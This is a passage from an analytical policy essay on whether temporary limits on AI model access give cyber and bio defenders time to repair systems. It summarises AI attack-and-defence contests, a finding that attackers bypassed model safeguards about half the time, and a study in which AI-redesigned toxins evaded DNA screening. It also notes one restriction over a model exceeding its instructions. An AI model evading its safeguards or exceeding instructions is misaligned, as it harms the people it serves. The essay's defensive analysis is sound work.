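Joshua Saxe (2026) makes this reply in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*. He argues that defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more computing power. They control the software and networks under attack, so they can check both with AI before release. They also have a strong reason to adopt new tools quickly because they are already losing, whereas skilled, well-funded attackers can get into almost any organization without AI. He adds that AI tools for tricking people into giving up passwords have existed for a few years and have not transformed crime.

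Checking code before release matters most for the treadmill problem. If a developer runs the newest model over every change to a program and fixes the flaws it finds before shipping, customers have no patches to install for those flaws. An attacker with the same model will find little, and one with a model five months behind will probably find even less. The developer must repeat the check with each generation, because a newer model may find flaws that the last one missed, but a developer with early access can do this before attackers can. Old code would still need a large cleanup, though the backlog would shrink as the work went on.

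This is a good argument about the makers of important software, but it is weaker about everyone else, partly because of Saxe's own point about skilled attackers. If a good team can already break into any organization, something other than defense must be protecting most of them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* suggests that most firms are protected because skilled attackers are scarce and don't have time to target them. Cheap AI would remove that protection even if it didn't make the best attackers any more skilled.

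Defenders' greater computing power may not be enough either. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the strongest AI increasingly needs a lot of computing each time someone uses it. Suppose a thorough search costs $1,000 per program. A hospital that runs 400 programs would need $400,000 to search them all, while an attacker could search just one for $1,000. If the next generation's best search cost five times as much, the hospital would need $2 million and the attacker $5,000.

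But thousands of hospitals run many of the same programs, and a single search by the supplier protects all of them. The cost problem is therefore serious for custom software and each hospital's network setup, but much less so for browsers and operating systems. Saxe would probably accept this distinction, since he says what matters is who adopts the new capabilities, how, and how fast.

### Two contests

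DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to see whether AI systems could find and repair flaws without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final. Seven systems worked for about 143 hours on widely used open-source programs in which the organizers had planted flaws. Most of the flaws were modeled on old ones but newly made, so that the AI could not have memorized them. To prove it had found a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program misbehave. A repair had to remove the flaw and keep the program working. Repairs earned three to six points, finds earned one or two, and late submissions earned less.

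In the final, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Early reports gave 77% and 61%, because the organizers had first counted 70 planted flaws. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 37% and repaired 25%. Teams in the final submitted repairs after 45 minutes on average.

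Those percentages combine the results of all seven systems, so a developer using only one should expect lower rates. Each project scored in the final also came with a test program that fed inputs to the right parts of the code, and many real projects don't have one. Results were more uneven on the 18 real flaws the systems found, which nobody had planted. CyberScoop reported that the systems repaired 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C, an older language that much basic software still uses.

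DARPA's much-quoted figure of $152 is the average cost of one successful task, which could be as small as judging whether a bug report was valid. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* put total spending at about $359,000, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw repaired, though that total also paid for work on real flaws. That is still cheap compared with the harm a serious flaw can do. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the finalists kept working after the competition and had found 83 more flaws in real software by March 2026.

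The AI Cyber Challenge had no attackers. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) had AI agents compete in 23 matches on the training platform Hack The Box. In each match, two teams received identical machines with weaknesses and had 15 minutes to protect their own while breaking into the other's. Each team had one agent attacking and one defending, all running on Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's mid-sized model of May 2025. This gave 46 attempts each at attacking and defending.

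| What counts as success | Successes out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gets into the other machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender repairs at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender repairs a flaw and keeps the service fully running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender does both and nobody gets in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders did much better than attackers on the loosest measure, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). Attackers did slightly better on the two stricter measures, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Defending agents often broke some things while fixing others, for instance by changing remote-login settings that didn't need fixing.

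Balassone and colleagues read the stricter results as rough parity, but 46 attempts are too few to show that. On the third measure in the table, the data are consistent with attackers being ahead by 22 percentage points or behind by 14. The sides also had different jobs and information. The defender had full control of its machine, while the attacker started with only a network address. Nobody broke into 33 of the machines, but only 7 defenders both repaired a flaw and kept everything running, so the attackers' own failures explain most of the other cases.

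Fifteen minutes is too short for most multi-stage attacks, and only one team gained full control of its opponent's machine. It is also too short to test a repair properly. Humans sometimes had to step in to redirect the agents. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software they tested, and they end by urging defenders to adopt it. The larger problem for the treadmill question is that a defender in this game repairs the one machine that matters directly and never has to get the repair to anyone else.

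### Where the time goes

Outside a contest, repair has five steps, and the clinic with the faulty booking program shows how differently AI affects them.

| Step | In the clinic's case | Effect of AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | A researcher notices the flaw | Very large |
| Fixing | The supplier's engineer changes the code | Large, but less reliable for older languages |
| Testing | The supplier checks the fix, and the clinic checks the link to the laboratory | Large where good automatic tests exist, small elsewhere |
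| Shipping | The supplier publishes the patch in April | Small |
| Installing | The clinic's technician updates the program in September | Small |

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defender-first release of Mythos Preview, offers the best evidence on the middle steps. *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* (Montenegro, 2026) relays Anthropic's figures from the first weeks. Partners reported more than 10,000 serious flaws, and in a sample of open-source projects that outsiders checked, about 91% of the model's findings were real. Yet maintainers had patched only 75 of 530 reported flaws, and a serious one typically took about two weeks to fix. Anthropic acknowledged that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. A month is too short to judge the final rate, but if each fix took two weeks and maintainers could work on all the reports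 at once, they would have patched far more than 14% of them. Most of the reports were presumably waiting for someone to work on them. PHP's maintainers needed ten weeks to ship one difficult repair, even with help from the companies that found the flaws.

Installing patches is slower still. The American telecom company Verizon studies data breaches each year, and its 2026 report covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, before the surge in AI bug-finding. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organizations took a median of 43 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be using, up from 32 the year before, and completely fixed only 26% of them, down from 38%.

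Verizon attributes slower patching to the number of flaws. According to IT Brew's *By the numbers*, the median organization had 16 known exploited flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. The workload rose by 45% and the median time to patch by 34%. Alex Pinto, the Verizon report's lead author, said that telling companies to patch faster is no longer an argument, because "It's impossible." The figures cover only two years, and other things changed too, but they suggest that better AI may not always shorten D. If a model finds ten times as many flaws, the people who install patches have ten times as many to consider. Unless they work faster, the queue grows and D gets longer.

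Other measurements differ a good deal:

- **All sectors:** Moody's found a median of 87 days for known exploited flaws, as Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reported. That is twice Verizon's figure, probably because the two studies cover different organizations and count differently.
- **Health care:** An official of ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, gave an average of 491 days, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors, in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. A few devices that nobody ever updates can pull an average far above the median.
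- **British businesses:** *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a government survey in which only 32% had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reports data from the security company Detectify on 1,293 firms, where 86% to 97% of unrepaired serious flaws were more than 90 days old. The data show that firms neglect some flaws for a long time, but not how fast they usually make repairs. If a firm fixes 90 of every 100 flaws within a week and ignores the other 10, nearly all of its open flaws will be old.

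New frontier models come out every two to three months, and open-weight equivalents follow in four to seven. A firm that needs two weeks for a fix and 60 to 90 days to install it finishes in about two and a half to three and a half months, before the open-weight equivalent arrives but usually after the next frontier model is out. Limits on successive models would overlap, but they would mostly work. Health care, at 491 days, is far beyond the six to ten months at which exposure becomes continuous. The clinic took six months from the researcher's report to the installed patch, so it might or might not finish in time.

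Even this comparison understates the defenders' disadvantage, because they have only days to close the patch gap. In the third quarter of 2026, 71% of vulnerability exploitation started within a week of disclosure, according to a figure from the security company Rapid7 reported by Pogorelec (2026). That figure covers only the small minority of flaws that attackers exploited. But even at their best, organizations fix 30% to 40% of known exploited flaws in the first week after detecting them, according to the Verizon report.

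AI could also help with installation. An agent could test the update on a copy of the clinic's system overnight and report to the technician whether the laboratory link still works. If the supplier ran the booking program as an online service, it could install the patch for every clinic at once. Both changes are possible with models already on sale, but they require the clinic or its supplier to reorganize its work, so a new generation of models does little by itself to speed up installation.

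The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reached a similar view in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), judging that AI's near-term advances probably favor attackers. Attackers can use AI to find flaws and build exploits in fewer steps. It is harder to shorten the work of defenders, who must confirm that alerts are real, coordinate several teams and deploy patches without interrupting anything important. The document is a rapid expert consultation without formal findings, and it acknowledges that there is no widely accepted way to measure these capabilities.

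The National Academies' long-run view is closer to Saxe's. They think AI might let defenders check and repair their systems continuously instead of in occasional audits, and that attackers could not easily copy this because defenders see their own systems from the inside. They accept that temporary limits on access address a real problem and may give defenders time to move to continuous repair, but they don't expect the limits to last as capabilities spread around the world.

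### Is attack easier to teach?

Another argument is that the gap comes from how developers train AI, so better models won't close it. Modern models improve partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works best when a computer can judge each attempt quickly and cheaply.

Montenegro, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, argues that a program can check whether an exploit ran, but that defense mostly has no equivalent test. Confirming that a network is safe would mean considering every route an attacker might take, and a network that nobody broke into today may not have faced a skilled attacker yet. He therefore expects more capable models to widen the gap between attackers and defenders about as often as they narrow it.

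The scoring rules of the AI Cyber Challenge show the difference. To prove a flaw, a system needed one input that made the program fail, which a machine can confirm in moments. Before accepting a repair, the organizers had to run the repaired program against the inputs every team had found and check that it still did its job. The second check depends on how good the tests are. A repair to the clinic's booking program might pass all the supplier's tests and still break the link to the laboratory, because the supplier never tested that link.

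No study cited here has trained one model to attack and another to defend with equal effort and compared how fast each improved, so the claim still rests on an argument about mechanisms. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* also says that cyberattack skills are easy to train by reinforcement learning, but it compares them with biological weapons, which need a laboratory, rather than with cyberdefense.

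The argument is also much stronger for some parts of defense than for others. A defender can use the same test as an attacker, which is whether an exploit works. If it works on the old version of a program and fails on the new one, a computer has checked the repair against that exploit, though not against others. Finding and fixing flaws should therefore benefit from the same training as attacking. Monitoring a network for intruders is different, because nobody can say for certain which alerts mattered. Montenegro himself recommends that defenders invest in measures they can check, such as closing a path through a network and testing that it stays closed. Mathematical proof gives defenders a test at least as strict as a successful exploit, since a computer either accepts or rejects a proof.

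### Defenses that outlast a generation

In Nagaraj and Lee's model, defenders must keep updating detection but need to remove each weakness only once. Patches fix one flaw at a time, though, so each newly found flaw requires more work. Other defenses remove a whole class of flaws or limit the damage any flaw can do, and a stronger AI model doesn't by itself make them obsolete.

| Defense | Does a stronger model force defenders to redo it? | What it leaves open |
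|---|---|---|
| Patch | Not for the same flaw, but new finds need new patches | Every flaw nobody has found yet |
| Detection rule | Often | Attacks that look like normal activity |
| Memory-safe language | No | Errors in the program's logic, and flaws in the tools that build it |
| Formal verification | No, while the code stays the same | Anything the proof did not cover |
| Isolation of systems | No, while the barrier holds | Everything on the attacker's side of the barrier |

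Many of the worst flaws in older software occur when a program reads or writes data outside the memory set aside for it. A memory-safe language such as Rust prevents most of these errors by refusing to build a program that contains them or by stopping the program when one occurs. Programmers can turn off some of these checks to gain speed. de Moura's *Lean* describes a case from Google, where engineers work on a Rust version of an image decoder. One of them, Jonathan Protzenko, proved mathematically that the decoder is safe at a point where it skips a check, which restored the safety guarantee without slowing the program down.

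Such a proof is an example of formal verification, which can cover every possible input, whereas ordinary tests can only try some. Until recently, it took experts years. In the master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (May 2026), Yao says that verified code still costs so much that companies rarely use it in real products. In an earlier trial, *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, the software research company Galois found that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many difficult steps of a proof alone but still needed an expert to act as its project manager.

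In October 2026, Anthropic published results from its work with the verification company Theorem. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, reusable components that other programs build on. The libraries all came from a Google project that tests important open-source software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs.

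RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes how Claude took a library's existing tests, which show where data enters it, and rewrote each one as a mathematical statement that no input within certain bounds can make the program fail. Claude then wrote a proof of the statement, which a separate program called Rocq checked, so nobody had to read or trust Claude's reasoning. Where an error in the library made the statement false, Claude repaired the error and proved the statement for the repaired version. It covered 239 entry points this way.

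Claude's proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or some 33 per instruction, and the proven statements cover every input up to 64 megabytes, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The work also turned up hundreds of errors, and Claude prepared fixes for them.

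This result is more interesting for the treadmill problem than another large count of flaws. If the proof is right, no later model, however capable, can find an input under 64 megabytes that makes that version of the library fail in the way the statement rules out. Defenders who had finished this work would not have to repeat it for the next generation of models.

### What the proofs leave out

Anthropic itself says that a verified program can still contain errors. Each proof holds only for its stated properties, inputs and assumptions. So far the proofs cover programs that do one thing at a time. These programs are built for RISC-V, a processor design that few ordinary computers and phones use, and run in a mathematical model of the Linux operating system. The same library built for a laptop has different instructions, so it needs its own proof. Each new version of the library also needs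 one, although Anthropic expects reusing earlier proofs to reduce the cost.

Someone also has to write down what the program is supposed to do. "Never fail" is easy to state for any program, but "never show one patient another patient's records" is a rule specific to the clinic's booking program, and the flaw that exposed the records need not make anything fail. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that training AI to verify software is considerably harder than training it to prove theorems, because software is messier than mathematics and people must first specify how each application should behave. Even then, he notes, real users do things that no designer expected.

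Newer models are getting better at finding logic bugs, which are errors in which a program breaks its own rules. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 old logic bugs in four open-source projects. Models read the code without being told what rule it broke. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2, the newest, found 15. Some of the gain came from memory, since the newer models had read about many of the older bugs in training. On the nine bugs that no model could recall, the three models found none, one and five. These numbers are small, but they rise across generations tested on the same programs with the same method.

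Mythos 5 found 20 of the 21 bugs by reviewing the code when the researchers told it which rule to check, and 11 when they did not. A developer who has written down a program's rules therefore starts with a large advantage over an attacker who has to guess them, which supports Saxe's point about control of the code. But the test exaggerates this advantage because the researchers supplied the exact rule each bug broke, and a developer with a list of 500 rules would not know which one to check first.

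The same work found new flaws in some of the tools that lasting defenses depend on. These tools included the Rust compiler, which turns Rust code into a working program and enforces Rust's guarantees; the part of Linux that checks small add-on programs before they run in the system's core; and Caliptra, a security component built into chips that ensures a device runs only approved software. A flaw in a compiler could in principle undermine many programs at once. But each of these tools is a single piece of software with expert maintainers, and a repair helps everyone who relies on it once they have updated. A few dozen such tools are much better targets for rechecking with each new model than millions of ordinary programs.

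### Who will adopt them

Isolation can limit an intrusion even when no one has found or fixed the flaw that allowed it. If a clinic keeps its booking program and its medical records on separate parts of its network, an intruder who gets into one still has to get into the other. Pinto recommends this separation because he thinks patching can't keep up, and Montenegro recommends it because a team can test whether the barrier holds.

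The organizations that most need lasting defenses are also the slowest to adopt them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls them trailing-edge organizations. They run old software, have few security staff and tend to spend more only after a successful attack. In the British survey, 40% of businesses used a second check besides a password, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Saxe's list of what defenders should fix first consists of such basics, including unpatched known flaws and networks without internal barriers. Firms that have not adopted a measure that has been cheap for years are unlikely to rewrite their software in Rust because a model can now help them do it.

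Suppliers can do some of this work for defenders. Montenegro notes that in September 2026 Microsoft began making passkeys, a replacement for passwords that a fake website cannot steal, the default in the service many companies use to manage logins, so customers now get the stronger protection without doing anything. Verified libraries could spread in the same way, because a clinic's supplier would receive them in an ordinary update without needing to know anything about proofs. The clinic would still have to install that update, and old medical devices whose makers have gone out of business would never receive it. A hospital can already build a barrier around such a device without AI, and would not need to rebuild it for each new AI model.

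## Does biology fit the same pattern?

People cite biology more often than any other field as favoring attack, mainly because nobody can repair the human body the way a software supplier can send one repair to all its customers. A pathogen also copies itself, so an attacker has to succeed only once, while defenders have to protect everyone the pathogen might reach. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites a RAND study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage.

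Attackers also face physical obstacles, however. Some of the experts Bengio and colleagues cite think novices would still struggle to acquire equipment and regulated materials and to carry out complex procedures. A model that can build exploits gives a criminal much of what an intrusion requires, but someone with a model that matches a virologist's knowledge still has to do the laboratory work. In biology, the spread time L therefore measures how long it takes for good advice to reach attackers, who may not be able to use it until much later.

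### Why repair takes years

The Covid-19 vaccines were the fastest ever developed, beating the previous record of about four years, set by the mumps vaccine in the 1960s. The American company Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and US regulators authorized it that December. Most of those eleven months went into testing the vaccine on people and preparing to manufacture it, so a better design tool would have saved little time. Vaccinating the public then took much of the following year, and many people never agreed to be vaccinated.

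Other defenses are slow for similar reasons. A government stockpiling protective equipment has to pay factories to make it, then replace it as it ages. Disease monitoring needs laboratories and trained staff, and ventilation has to be improved one building at a time.

AI can speed up parts of this. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* notes that designed proteins can capture a pathogen so that a test can detect it. It also notes that some groups have made proteins that bind to influenza viruses or the Covid-19 virus, which could lead to treatments. Toner has heard people argue that the newest models could produce vaccines against viruses designed with older models. She thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, but each vaccine would still need trials and factories.

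### One long gap

AI models spread much faster than these defenses can grow. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and the tests of cyber skills found a lag of four to seven months. Some specialized biological tools have no lag because their developers publish them. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that rated 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools as having high misuse potential. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, or about one in seven of the top tools. The rating took accessibility into account, so open tools were more likely to get a high rating.

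Suppose that defenses against engineered pathogens take ten years to build, that a comparable open-weight model is released six months after the first dangerous one, and that the chance of a serious attack is 1% a year after that release until the defenses are ready. The chance of at least one attack is then about 9.1%. If the original developers and governments delayed the open-weight model by another six months, the chance would fall to 8.6%. If governments instead built the defenses in five years, it would fall to 4.4%.

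Half a percentage point matters a lot when the harm could be a pandemic, so a delay is useful even if nobody takes advantage of the extra time. But no plausible restriction on models would last as long as the repair takes. The stronger case for a restriction depends on what people build while it is in force.

Biology also differs from software in how a limit on access could become permanent. Engineers fix one batch of software flaws, and then a new model may find others. A virus that could cause a pandemic today could probably still cause one in five years, so one dangerous capability is enough to create a risk that lasts for years. The pressure for a lasting limit would exist even if AI progress stopped, because it comes more from slow repair (a large D) than from frequent new models (a small G).

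A lasting limit could also slow people who build the defenses. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND team's proposal that covers biological data as well as AI models. Much of drug companies' data is already private, so the team worries more about open data and tools from universities and research institutes. Guerra, a team member, wants large public projects to produce data for curing diseases, with a tiered system that gives legitimate scientists access to the data sets most open to misuse. Axios warns that restricting public data could slow scientific progress. Tiered access would reduce that risk, but somebody would have to decide who counts as a legitimate scientist, and critics already object to AI companies having that kind of power.

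### The gap in DNA screening

DNA order screening is the clearest case in biology of new AI tools reopening a gap that defenders had closed. Laboratories buy custom DNA from specialist companies, and screening software compares the orders with known toxins and pathogens. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the company's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, began to worry in the fall of 2023 that someone could use open-source AI tools to redesign a known toxin so that the software would no longer recognize it.

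Horvitz and his colleagues tested this on computers, working with DNA suppliers and makers of screening software. According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, they generated roughly 76,000 digital designs based on 72 harmful proteins and ran them through four screening tools. The tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the altered versions. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Science* as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* and concluded that the existing software could not reliably detect the altered versions.

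Of the four tools, two did fairly well at first, one had mixed results, and one let most of the altered versions through, according to Schneier's *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race*. Ticong's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (2025) reports that one tool flagged only about 23% of the altered versions. Three of the tools then received updates, and the average detection rate afterward was 72%.

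The detection rate was higher among the designs that matter more, those more likely to work. Many of the altered designs probably wouldn't work as the original protein did, and a toxin that doesn't work is harmless. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a preprint on the same project, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues counted only the designs that computer predictions rated as more likely to keep their function. The updated tools detected 97% of those on average. The predictions could be wrong, but a later laboratory study with harmless proteins suggested that the design tools may not be good enough to produce proteins that both keep working and escape the updated software.

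Less than two years passed between Horvitz's question and the published repair, which is fast for biology. The repair was a software update that a few software makers could apply for all their customers. Nobody had to limit access to the design tools, which were already public. Instead, the team shared the discovery only with people it judged safe to tell until the updates were ready.

The repair doesn't protect against suppliers that don't screen. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* attributes the lack of international action to the complexity of the problem and the expense of regulation. It suggests that free, automatic screening might persuade countries to act if they fear putting their own companies at a disadvantage.

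In July 2026 some of the same researchers reported a harder test of the updated software in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler et al., 2026). Two of the four screening tools handled it without any change, and newer versions of the other two improved on earlier results. The researchers concluded that updated tools are effective against the design tools in wide use. But the test reused designs from the first study, and only those that at least three of the four screening tools had already caught. It showed that the repair was more robust than previously demonstrated, but not how the software would handle designs from a newer generation of tools.

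Wittmann and colleagues expect the software to become less effective as design tools improve, because it recognizes hazards by their resemblance to known ones. They want software that predicts what a protein does, but say that early efforts are not ready for use on real orders. They think current design tools mostly cannot produce the kind of protein that would make such software necessary.

People disagree about whether that next step would end the cycle, much as they do about depletion in software. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that a model could learn what a harmful function requires, because physics and chemistry tightly constrain which of the enormous number of possible proteins do anything. It proposes starting with toxins, the easiest targets, and moving on to more complicated hazards. If this works, later design tools would have much less room to escape detection. *A system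 capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* predicts that screening will prevent widespread access to credible pandemic agents for perhaps many years, while advances in protein design gradually undermine it. Schneier is not optimistic about this arms race.

Horvitz imagines screening tools that update constantly in the background, as Windows does. This would require continual maintenance rather than new restrictions, and it could work for a long time if each update came before attackers learned to use the latest design tools. But developers publish many of those tools, so defenders often get no head start and have to look for the next gap on their own initiative, as Horvitz did.

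### How much do models help a novice?

All of this matters less if AI gives an untrained person little practical help. The models do very well on written tests. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Toner notes that early that year, OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

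Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus, using safe stand-ins.

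The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. In the AI group 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and got further on most tasks even when they didn't finish. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

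The trial is the best public evidence on the question, but it was too small given how few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a moderate one. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and those steps would probably have made success rarer in both groups. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since newer models, better tools and more practiced users might all increase the effect.

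The trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out in February 2026, by which time Anthropic alone had released two newer leading models. If a new model arrives every two or three months, a trial of this kind can't produce results on the newest one in time, so developers must decide how to release it without the most useful evidence.

### Thresholds that depend only on the model

Developers have responded to this uncertainty with precaution. Bengio and colleagues describe how three of them handled it in 2025:

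- **OpenAI** treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking as having "High" capability in this field, a level at which a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm. It said that it lacked definitive evidence and was being cautious.
- **Anthropic** released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections, because it could not rule out that further tests would show the model had crossed its threshold.
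- **Google DeepMind** added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk.

These measures mostly limit what a model will answer rather than who can use it. The public gets the new model, but filters block certain requests. This restricts ordinary users far less than a defender-first release does, although the filters may seriously hinder legitimate virologists.

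The filters will be hard to remove, however. Bengio and colleagues describe all three thresholds as depending on what the model can do, not on how well society could cope with an attack. A developer that can't rule out danger in one model will find it even harder to do so for a more capable successor. Better vaccines or cleaner air would not lower the model's capability, so under these rules they would not by themselves justify removing the filters. The restriction therefore stays on the same capabilities through every generation, which makes it closer to a lasting ban than to a rolling limit.

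The filters don't stop everyone. The International AI Safety Report found in late 2025 that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts.

The evidence is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report an Anthropic study in which models without safeguards gave substantial help with stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon, while earlier studies, many of them small, had found little or no effect. They also report disagreement about whether AI mainly helps people who already have expertise or opens the field to novices. Hong and colleagues tested only novices, so their result is weak evidence of how much the same models could help a trained scientist with bad intentions.

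### Defenses that work against any pathogen

Biology has a rough equivalent of memory-safe languages and isolated networks in defenses that don't depend on knowing which pathogen is coming.

| Defense | If a new pathogen appears | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine or drug for one pathogen | Developers must adapt it or start again | Testing and manufacturing take time |
| Broad-spectrum antiviral or universal flu vaccine | It may still work on related viruses | Developers must still prove it in people |
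| Protective masks | They still work | People need to have them and wear them |
| Cleaner indoor air | It still works | It helps only against diseases that spread through the air |
| Early detection of unusual outbreaks | It still works if it doesn't rely on a list of known pathogens | Someone has to act on the alarm |

A mask filters particles whatever virus they carry and whichever AI model helped someone make it. If a government had enough masks for essential workers, cleaned the air in crowded buildings and could spot an outbreak early, much of that protection would carry over to every later generation of models. The repair time would be long for the first generation and short for later ones. This would nearly end the treadmill problem for airborne diseases, because a new model would no longer justify a new limit by itself. These defenses would do little against toxins or diseases that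 spread by other routes, for which defenders would still need DNA screening, medicines and safeguards on models.

These defenses would also reduce ordinary flu and other natural outbreaks, so governments have a reason to buy them even if the dispute about AI isn't settled. But the work is expensive and scattered, and nobody gets the whole benefit. Bengio and colleagues note that individual organizations tend to invest too little in such protections, and that there is little evidence of how well they work against AI-related risks.

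Some defenses cost much more than others. If a government bought reusable masks for 30 million essential workers at $30 each, it would spend $900 million, or $90 million a year if the masks lasted ten years. Spending $20,000 on cleaner air in each of 100,000 schools would add $2 billion before running costs, without covering offices, shops, hospitals or buses. These prices are assumptions, chosen to show that masks only need to be bought, while cleaner air requires a construction program.

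Actual spending is hard to compare with these sums because few organizations separate biological defenses from other work on AI risks. Bengio and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute awarded up to £4 million for projects to protect societal systems. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical solutions for AI resilience, but it is unclear how much will go to biology. Bengio and colleagues judge known spending on resilience to be small compared with investment in AI. Private investment in generative AI alone reached $33.9 billion in 2024.

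A restriction on AI models that gains six months or a year would therefore give a government time to buy masks, update screening software and expand an existing monitoring program, but far too little time to refit most of a country's buildings or develop a vaccine for a disease that nobody has yet seen.

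## Have temporary restrictions on AI models ended so far?

The table below covers nine limits on access to AI models, one from 2019 and eight from 2026. Most of the dates and reasons come from the companies' own announcements, which are good evidence of what the companies promised but weaker evidence of why they promised it.

| Start | What was held back | Stated reason | Stated end condition | When anyone could get something comparable | Restricted tier left afterward? |
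|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2019 | OpenAI's full GPT-2 | Fake news, impersonation, spam | Public review after six months | August 2019 (a replica); November 2019 (GPT-2 itself) | No |
| 5 Feb 2026 | Fewer refusals on cyber work with GPT-5.3-Codex | Defenders and attackers make similar requests | None | June 2026 (GLM-5.2) | Yes |
| 7 Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Skill at finding and exploiting flaws | Safeguards that reliably prevent misuse | General ability: 9 June (Fable 5). Cyber skill: late August (GLM-5.3), disputed | Yes |
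| 14 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.4-Cyber | The model refuses less | None | Perhaps August (GLM-5.3), not directly tested | Yes |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Same as Mythos Preview | A wider program for approved users, no date | Perhaps August, since its cyber skill is close to Mythos Preview's | Yes |
| 12 June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by US government order | A reported way around Fable 5's safeguards | None that Anthropic was told of | 1 July (Fable 5 restored) | Yes, Mythos 5 |
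| 10 Aug 2026 | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Misuse, or the model exceeding its instructions | None | No match known by November | Yes |
| Sept 2026 | Advanced cyber work with GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's "Critical" risk rating | Access for approved defenders to follow testers | No match known by November | Yes |
| 5 Nov 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | "Critical" risk rating | Access for all customers of one vetted program | No match known by November | Yes |

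Some of these limits have ended, but no company or government lifted one because defenders had finished their repairs.

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent English, but published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam, and promised to discuss the policy again in six months. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own replica of the full model in August.

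GPT-2 is the only case in the table in which the developer eventually released everything and kept no restricted version. It is a poor guide to 2026, though, because nobody had to fix anything before the release. OpenAI also restricted the next generation, GPT-3, which it introduced in June 2020, seven months after the GPT-2 limits ended. People could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's own service, and they had to join a waiting list until November 2021. OpenAI's reasons for this were partly commercial, so it was already hard to tell a safety measure from a business model.

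### Anthropic released the model but kept back the skill

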